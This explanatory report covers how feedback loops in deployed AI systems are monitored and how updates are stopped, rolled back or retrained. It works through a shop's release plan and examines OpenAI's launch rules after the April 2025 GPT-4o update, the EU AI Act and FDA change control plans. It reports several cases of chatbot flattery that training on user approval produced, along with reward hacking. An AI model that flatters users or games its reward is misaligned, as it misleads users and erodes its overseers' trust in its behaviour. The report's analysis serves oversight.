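Anthropic's privacy controls slowed the 2025 investigation. They limit when engineers can see users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. This protects people who discuss their health or work with a chatbot, but it kept engineers from examining many of the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs. It also makes the evidence less representative, since the conversations engineers can read most easily come from people who chose to report something.

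A company can instead use software that summarises conversations and shows staff only the totals. Rao and colleagues quote the developers of Clio, Anthropic's tool of this kind, who describe a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off". Suppose such a tool reports only on groups of at least 1,000 people. If a chatbot with 20,000 users treats a vulnerable 2% of them badly, those 400 people will never appear as a separate group. A lower minimum would reveal the group to staff but would also make its members easier to identify.

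Removing names from logs does not fully protect users' privacy. According to research that Rao and colleagues cite, the times and details of a person's activity can identify them, and software that looks for personal information often misses sensitive subjects such as sexual stories. The law or a contract with a business customer may also prevent a company from sharing its logs with outside investigators.

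Deleting old conversations protects privacy, but it makes a fixed baseline harder to keep. If a company deletes chats after 30 days and thinks of a new test in June, it can't apply that test to January's chats. It can keep January's totals for the tests it already had. For new tests, it can store a smaller set of conversations from people who agreed, or rerun the old version of the model on prompts its staff wrote.

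### The evidence on current practice

Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They identify several gaps, including insufficient research on feedback loops between people and AI systems. Much of their discussion of these loops covers ones that developers want, such as using customers' comments to improve a model. But one participant asked how to document the ways people change their behaviour after using a system, and another asked how to monitor drift when the team keeps intervening in response to what it finds. These questions remain open because the workshops collected difficulties rather than tested solutions.

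Of the 94 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues, 78 presented a monitoring approach or tool, but only nine of these included an evaluation in live production. Another 24 reported tests offline or under controlled conditions, and 45 reported no formal evaluation. The 45 may still work, since many of the sources are product websites, where one would not expect a careful study. But when a vendor reports having monitored more than 10 billion predictions, this shows that customers use the product, not that it finds faults in their models.

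The usual measurements are also poorly suited to feedback loops. Many of the sources cover monitoring for changes in a model's inputs or predictions, but only two cover monitoring for concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. The hospital's extra care for high-risk patients causes this kind of drift. Naveed and colleagues add that a corrective action can remove the outcome that a team needs to check a prediction, and they list monitoring under intervention as an unsolved problem.

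Naveed and colleagues divide a system into five layers, from the incoming data to the effects on users and the business. No source covered all five, and only eight covered four. Sources most often mentioned the difficulty of finding which part of a system had caused a fault, and a hidden feedback loop makes this harder.

### Who checks, and how often

Rao and colleagues also leave open how often to monitor. For feedback loops, the team can start with the register of routes and should check each route at least about as often as an output can return by it. The editor of the coffee shop's help pages should therefore check new articles before they go online, while the assistant team needs to compare the current version with the first one only before each quarterly update.

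Each check needs an owner, as each route in the register does. In Naveed and colleagues' review, 30 sources reported unclear responsibilities and missing skills, which were among the most common difficulties. The shop should also write down in advance what result would make the owner act. If nobody would act differently at an error rate of 8% than at 2%, the shop can drop the check and use the 17 hours a quarter for something else.

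## Planning how an update is stopped and undone

A warning helps only if someone has decided in advance how to respond to it. In April 2025, just before a launch, OpenAI had to decide whether to release an update that had good metrics but that its testers had doubts about. A team can make much of that decision earlier by writing a plan for each release. The plan needs to state the expected effects in numbers, the limits that trigger action, who can stop the update, and the date for checking slow effects. It also needs to include a tested rollback.

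### A release plan on one page

The coffee machine shop could fit its plan on one page. Suppose it handles 600 chats a day, a tenth of them about warranties, and is about to release version 5 of its support assistant.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Update | Version 5, trained further on last quarter's chats |
| Who gets it | A random 25% of customers for three weeks from 2 November, then everyone if the results stay within the limits |
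| Expected benefit | Chats passed to staff fall from 30% to 26% |
| Expected side effect | Wrong answers in warranty chats rise from 20% to 22% |
| Stop at once | A single answer that could injure someone, such as advice to open a machine under pressure |
| Stop after counting | 79 or more wrong answers in 290 warranty chats |
| Pause and investigate | Two senior staff independently find the answers odd, or chats passed to staff fall below 20% |
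| Who can stop it | The support manager, without anyone's approval, or her deputy out of hours |
| Rollback | Version 4 with its instructions, settings and search index. Last test: 26 October, 40 minutes |
| What rollback leaves | Logged chats (training team), customer notes (assistant team), help articles (help-page editor), customers with wrong information (support manager) |
| Slow effects | On 1 February, compare version 5 with version 1, and chat topics with telephone topics |

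The expected side effect comes from the shop's earlier spreadsheet. The shop would accept wrong answers in 22% of chats for now, but not in 30%. In 290 chats, staff would find about 64 wrong answers at the 22% rate and about 87 at the 30% rate. If the shop set the limit at 87, it would fail to stop a version with a true rate of 30% about half the time. With the limit at 79, it would stop an acceptable version about 2% of the time and a version with a 30% rate about 86% of the time.

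The plan also limits how far the number of chats reaching the staff can fall below what was expected, because a large drop may mean that the assistant has improved or that it is failing to pass on customers it cannot help. Under a similar rule, Meta's character-chatbot team holds back versions that score too high on its reward model.

The support manager needs the power to stop the update without anyone else's approval, because waiting to stop a bad version does more harm than stopping a good one. If she stops a good version, customers use version 4 for a few more days, but if she waits for a meeting about a bad one, they get wrong answers until the meeting ends. It would also help if her bonus did not depend on version 5, so that she had no financial reason to let a bad update continue.

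A rollback can fail if version 5 saves its notes on customers in a format that version 4 can't read, or if the search index has changed in the meantime. Staff therefore need to practise the rollback on some live chats, using notes that version 5 has written. Since the shop rents its language model, it also needs the supplier's written promise to keep the model behind version 4 available until after the February review.

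### Nine more versions in two days

The shop has three months between updates, but Cursor can release a new version of its coding agent every five hours. That leaves enough time for most feedback, which usually arrives within an hour. But if a version causes a bug that appears only when a colleague runs the code two days later, Cursor could release nine more versions before anyone notices.

By then the fault is hard to trace, because each version was live for only five hours and may have trained on data that its predecessors produced. To go back to the version before the fault, Cursor would need at least the last 11 checkpoints, or about a hundred for an effect that takes three weeks to show.

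The delay before feedback arrives may well grow. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks in the background, with users returning every few hours or less often. They expect feedback to be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. If feedback took 12 hours and the update cycle stayed at five hours, two more versions would go out before the feedback arrived.

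A team can update less often, find a faster signal or expose fewer users. If an agent handles 10,000 tasks an hour, a fault that spoils one task in 1,000 and persists in all later versions will spoil about 10 tasks every hour.

| Remedy | Further versions within the delay | Tasks spoiled before the effect shows |
|---|---|---|
| None: effect shows after 48 hours, update every 5 hours | 9 | 480 |
| Slower updates: one every 50 hours | 0 | 480 |
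| Faster signal: a sign of the fault after 4 hours | 0 | 40 |
| Smaller exposure: 5% of tasks | 9 | 24 |

Slower updates make a fault easier to trace and undo, but the fault still spoils just as many tasks. With slower updates, the model also trains on data from an older version of itself, which Cursor tries to avoid.

A faster signal is the best remedy if it is accurate. Running a project's automated tests right after an edit would reveal some of the bugs that colleagues would otherwise find two days later. Thumbs-up ratings are also fast, but they were misleading in April 2025, so the team should check on past versions that the early signal predicted the later effect.

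Smaller exposure works well here because the effect takes time to appear, however many people use the agent. It works less well when the team needs a certain number of cases. The shop needs 290 warranty chats to judge version 5, which takes about 19 days with a quarter of its customers and five days with all of them. If the true error rate is 30%, about 87 customers get a wrong answer either way before the shop has enough chats. Starting small still reduces the number of customers affected by faults that show up sooner, and the number who get wrong answers while staff are counting the errors.

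Cursor could combine the remedies by giving the newest checkpoint to 5% of users and a checkpoint at least two days old to everyone else. The agent would still learn from data collected with its latest version. But the signal is noisy, so Jackson and colleagues need large batches of data, and each batch would take 20 times as long to collect with 5% of the traffic.

### From new instructions to retraining

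Once someone decides to act, the fastest responses change the least.

| Response | Rough time | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions | Hours | The prompt | The weights, the reward and the training data |
| Rollback | Minutes to a day | The version in use | The reward, logged data, other systems' copies, users' habits and older faults |
| Repaired reward | Hours to weeks | The direction of later training | The habit, until further training removes it |
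| Filtered data | Days to weeks | The next training set | Current models, models already in training and whatever the filter misses |
| Retraining from a clean checkpoint | Weeks to months | What the model has learned since that checkpoint | Everything outside the model |

A team will usually need more than one way to stop or undo an update. In April 2025, OpenAI used new instructions to limit the model's flattery until it finished rolling back an update. The rollback took about a day because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

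**New instructions** are also an update, made in a hurry. Anthropic's instruction to keep answers short made Claude Code worse at coding, even though it had been tested for weeks. Instructions also hide the fault from the monitors, which count fewer cases when a line in the prompt suppresses it. The team may then conclude that the next version no longer has the fault. Running the same test prompts with and without the line shows whether the weights still produce it.

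A rollback restores the old model but doesn't undo the effects the new one has already had. If the shop goes back to version 4 on 23 November, the assistant will still read version 5's notes until the last of them expire 60 days later, on 22 January. Help articles may contain version 5's mistakes. If another team has adjusted its software to version 5's topic tags, it will see a second unexplained jump. The rollback also won't correct a customer who mistakenly thinks his grinder has a two-year warranty.

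The small release makes version 5's effects easier to undo. In three weeks, about 315 customers asked version 5 about a warranty, few enough for staff to read every chat and write to everyone who got a wrong answer. The editor can check each help article that changed after 2 November, and the assistant team can delete version 5's notes if each note records which version wrote it. Customers' habits are harder to undo. If customers have learned to trust the assistant without looking at the manual, they will trust version 4 in the same way, whether or not its answers are right.

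**A repaired reward** stops the damage from growing but may do little to reverse it. In the earlier example, five updates with a weight of 0.4 on users' approval raised flattery from 20% to 65% of answers. If the team then lowers the weight to exactly one third, the flattering and candid answers score the same and flattery stays at 65%. At 0.3, the candid answer leads by 0.02, and by the same formula it takes ten more updates of the same strength to bring flattery back to 20%. With no weight on approval, the candid answer leads by 0.2 and a single update is enough. The team therefore has to choose whether to remove the pressure toward flattery or reverse it. Cursor reversed the pressure on its Composer model when it began to count broken tool calls as failures.

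**Filtering training data** protects only models that have not yet trained on it, as OpenAI found when goblins turned up in GPT-5.5. The simplest filter removes everything that the faulty version produced. For the shop, it would remove 3,150 of the quarter's roughly 54,000 chats, or 6%. If all the shop's customers had used version 5 for those three weeks, it would remove 23%. This filter needs a version number on every chat, and it still misses later chats in which version 4 repeats a mistake from a help article.

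**Retraining from a clean checkpoint** is the most thorough response, if the team can find one. The team can test each stored checkpoint and take the latest that passes, but the tests cover only faults that somebody has thought of. A loop that grew by 2% with each update has no obvious starting date. OpenAI's chief executive said that even the version of GPT-4o the company restored in April 2025 was too flattering. The team also has to repair the reward and the data before retraining, or the new model will learn the same fault again. Retraining also discards later versions' improvements.

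None of these responses reaches posts on the web, other companies' models or the people who have already acted on an answer.

### OpenAI's launch rules since April 2025

In its May 2025 account of GPT-4o's flattery, OpenAI committed to explicitly approving a model's behaviour before each launch. Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality would formally count as reasons to block a launch. The company would act on indirect measurements or qualitative signs, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Under this rule, the testers who found GPT-4o slightly off could have delayed its launch.

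OpenAI also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to add an "alpha" phase in which volunteers test a version and give feedback before launch. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Because there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch", it promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

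These changes are sensible, but they don't include a threshold for stopping a launch or specify who has the power to stop one. "Slightly off" is hard to act on, but a team can make it more usable by deciding in advance what happens next, as the shop does for cases where two senior staff agree. A pause of a few days would give someone time to turn the impression into a test. Anthropic's existing test for flattery would have been a good start for OpenAI.

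Later releases offer some evidence of how the rules work. OpenAI dealt with GPT-5.5's tendency to mention goblins by adding an instruction. It also released GPT-5.6 Sol even though its own simulation had predicted more serious misbehaviour in coding than with GPT-5.5. Neither decision clearly breaks the rules, which leave room for judgement, and publishing the forecasts fits the promise to explain limitations. But the second case suggests that a known and fairly serious fault does not block a launch by itself. The best evidence that qualitative signs can stop a launch would be a version that OpenAI held back because testers disliked it, but outsiders seldom learn about such versions.

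### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act explicitly mentions feedback loops. Most of its requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in lending, hiring and policing, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Three of its provisions are relevant to updates.

Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 15* covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Their developers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. The paragraph also suggests backup or fail-safe plans as a way to make systems robust, and a tested rollback would be one example.

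The wording is narrow. It refers to "possibly biased outputs", but an accurate prognosis can also harm patients by leading doctors to withhold treatment. It also refers to systems that "continue to learn", which the European Commission's *Recital 128* describes as automatically adapting how they carry out their functions. A model that adjusts itself every night clearly fits that description, but one that engineers retrain by hand once a year fits it less well, even though the feedback loop can be just as strong.

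Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Outside biometrics, the listed high-risk uses need only an internal assessment by the provider. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, however, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

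This gives a provider a good reason to write a release plan early. A lender could state that it will retrain every quarter, that the data will include a random sample of applicants, and that the error rate must not rise by more than 2 percentage points in any group. Updates within those limits would need no new assessment. The provision also gives the lender a reason to describe the limits so broadly that almost any update would fit.

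The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to follow a written monitoring plan and to collect and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as it is in use. Where relevant, this monitoring must include the system's interaction with other AI systems, where many hidden feedback loops occur. But it does not cover sensitive operational data held by police forces, so a provider of patrol software may lack access to the patrol records it needs to detect a runaway loop.

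In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the requirements those systems must meet, including Article 15.

| Provision | Date |
|---|---|
| Article 15(4), for listed uses such as lending and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 15(4), for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Articles 43(4) and 72 | Formally 2 August 2026, but they depend on the postponed rules |
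| The European Commission's template for monitoring plans | Due by 2 September 2027 |

The third row needs some explanation. Articles 43 and 72 are not among the postponed parts of the Act, so they follow the general starting date in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended text. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* accordingly lists the monitoring duty as applicable since August 2026 for AI in regulated products. But the duty is to check compliance with requirements that do not apply until 2028, so providers probably have little to check before then.

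The European Union's high-risk rules will also exempt systems already in use on the starting date unless their design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A bank that releases its credit model in November 2027 could stay outside the rules for years, depending largely on whether retraining counts as a significant design change. The shop's assistant would not be high-risk, and a general chatbot that flatters people normally would not be either.

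### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed scheme for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer normally needs new permission for a significant change to a device, but it can use a predetermined change control plan to request permission for a series of future changes when it first applies.

According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the plan has three parts:

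- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, with the results that each must achieve
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current edition, keeps the same three parts. The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. A manufacturer that makes a significant change outside the plan, or does not follow the protocol, will probably need a new application. The FDA can seize devices or go to court if a manufacturer departs from its plan. It also recommends that the label warn users that updates may change how the device performs.

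An FDA rule prevents the moving baseline described in the section on monitoring. Manufacturers bring many devices to the American market by showing that they are equivalent to an older device. If the older device has changed under its plan, the FDA compares the new one with the version it cleared before those changes. A changed version can become the standard only after a fresh review, so a manufacturer cannot lower the standard through a series of small updates that nobody reviewed together.

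Required tests can mislead when the model has influenced the test data. Suppose a plan allows a hospital's risk model to retrain each year if its accuracy on the latest records stays above a set level. A model that leads doctors to give up on treatable patients could pass every year, because those patients die as predicted. Both the FDA's protocol and the European documentation would be more useful if manufacturers also had to test on cases that the model had not influenced.

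### Reward Reports

A feedback loop runs across many updates, but a release plan covers only one. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) proposed a document that a team keeps revising while its system is in use. They argue that model cards, the usual summaries of a model's purpose and test results, describe a model at one moment and leave out why its designers chose its goal and what would change their minds.

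A Reward Report has six sections:

| Section | Examples of what it records |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, and since when |
| Optimisation intent | The measures in the reward, other measures that the team watches, and known cases of reward hacking |
| Institutional interface | Whom the system affects, and how they can contest its decisions |
| Implementation | How the team built the reward, and how data return for retraining |
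| Evaluation | Test results, and how far they apply to real use |
| System maintenance | When the team will revise the report, which events require an earlier revision, and a log of changes |

The last section comes closest to a release plan. Gilbert and colleagues suggest reopening the report when a measurement falls outside its safe limits, or when a group of affected people demands an audit under a right the report gives them. Most release plans, including the shop's, give such power only to staff.

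Gilbert and colleagues' main example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta designed to improve through users' feedback and released in August 2022. In their report on it, they ask how often Meta would retrain the model, which outputs would make the designers take it offline, and who could veto its public use. They also wrote reports for a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic-control project. These examples show how to fill in the form, but not whether teams that use it catch more faults or catch them sooner.

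Companies may have a reason to leave the form blank. An earlier white paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), links reward hacking to legal liability, because courts may ask whether a harm was foreseeable. A company that has listed a failure in its own report will struggle to argue that the failure was unforeseeable. A legal duty to keep such records would reduce the advantage of leaving failures out.

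The shop can file each quarter's release plan with the actual results next to the expected ones, so it does not need a separate document. After two years, it will have eight pages that show how good its forecasts are and how far the assistant has moved from version 1.

### Learning by releasing

Even in a careful plan, some of the expected numbers will be guesses until people use the new version. OpenAI argues that it can test in advance for severe risks it knows about, but that real use helps it notice subtler problems such as a change in tone. Rao and colleagues likewise find that tests before release cannot account for the dynamics of real use. This argument is strongest for feedback loops, because the data that a new model brings about do not exist until someone uses it. To find out whether poor ads teach people to ignore ads, Google had to show poor ads to some people for months. On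 this view, the responsible course is to release updates in small steps and watch closely.

The objection to releasing an update in small steps is that the people who get it first are harmed if it goes wrong, and most of them never agreed to take that risk. ChatGPT's users in April 2025 did not choose a more flattering model, and OpenAI had not told them about it. Later users and the company benefit from what is learned. The people at risk may not be users at all. A patient, a loan applicant or a resident of a heavily patrolled street cannot decline an update.

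An opt-in phase like OpenAI's "alpha" answers part of the objection, but volunteers are a poor sample of users. Suppose that 2% of all users are vulnerable to a fault but only 0.5% of volunteers are, and that the fault affects one vulnerable person in ten. A random group of 4,000 users would include about eight cases, while 4,000 volunteers would include about two, with a 13.5% chance of none. Volunteers also know they are testing something, so they may be more careful than people who simply want an answer.

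The case for releasing an update to learn its effects is weaker if the team could have learned them without a release. For the April 2025 update, it probably could have. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, and running an existing test for flattery might have shown why. Instead, the fault was found through real use, after users had been exposed to it. The case for learning by release is much stronger for slow changes in habit, which neither a replay of old conversations nor a week of staff testing can reveal. Even then, the team learns little without a comparison group and someone looking at the results. A company that gives an untested update to everyone at once has no comparison group, so it learns less, and it exposes more people to any fault.

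Keeping the old version can also do harm, since its faults continue while the team hesitates. That is a reason to release an update once the cheaper tests are done, but it doesn't settle who should bear the harm from the update's mistakes. Where money can put a mistake right, the company can pay. The shop could tell the 25% of customers that they are using a new version, offer them a person instead, and honour any warranty that the assistant wrongly promised. If 90 customers got a false promise, one in ten of them later made a claim and each repair cost $60, the shop would pay $540. A hospital cannot make up for a death with money, so it needs stronger evidence before the first patient, independent ethical review, and a comparison that leaves no one with less care than before.
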